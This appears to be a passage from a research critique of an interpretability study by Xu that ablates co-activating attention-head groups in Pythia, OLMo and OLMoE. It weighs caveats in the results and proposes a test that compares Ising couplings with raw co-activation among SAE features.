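In the two ordinary models, removing the groups did more damage than removing random heads. The loss understates the effect for Pythia on natural text, where the score of the correct word fell by 3 logits and accuracy dropped from 28% to 21%. In OLMoE, removing the group improved predictions, and improved them even more on text outside the set where Xu had found the group. This group came from the statistically successful division by route, so heads can have a real pattern of co-activation without doing useful work together.

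The positive results warrant some caution. A group no different from random heads would still do more damage than all five random sets one time in six. Xu used labels for known types of head to choose the number of communities and the group to test. On natural text, the OLMo group came from the first two layers, while its random sets could come from any layer, so some of the difference may be because early heads matter more in general.

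Xu did not ablate the mutual-information groups, although those groups had matched the known types of head about twice as well as the Ising groups had. We therefore can't tell whether the Ising model helped. A direct test would build a marginal and a conditional graph from the same SAE features and text, with equal numbers of links, and then focus on pairs where the graphs disagree, either because raw co-activation is strong but the coupling is near zero, or because the coupling is strong but there is almost no correlation. After matching the pairs for firing rate and activation strength, researchers could remove each feature alone and then both together on new documents. If the couplings identify features that work together, the effect of removing both should differ from the sum of the separate effects more often for strongly coupled pairs than for pairs that merely fire together.
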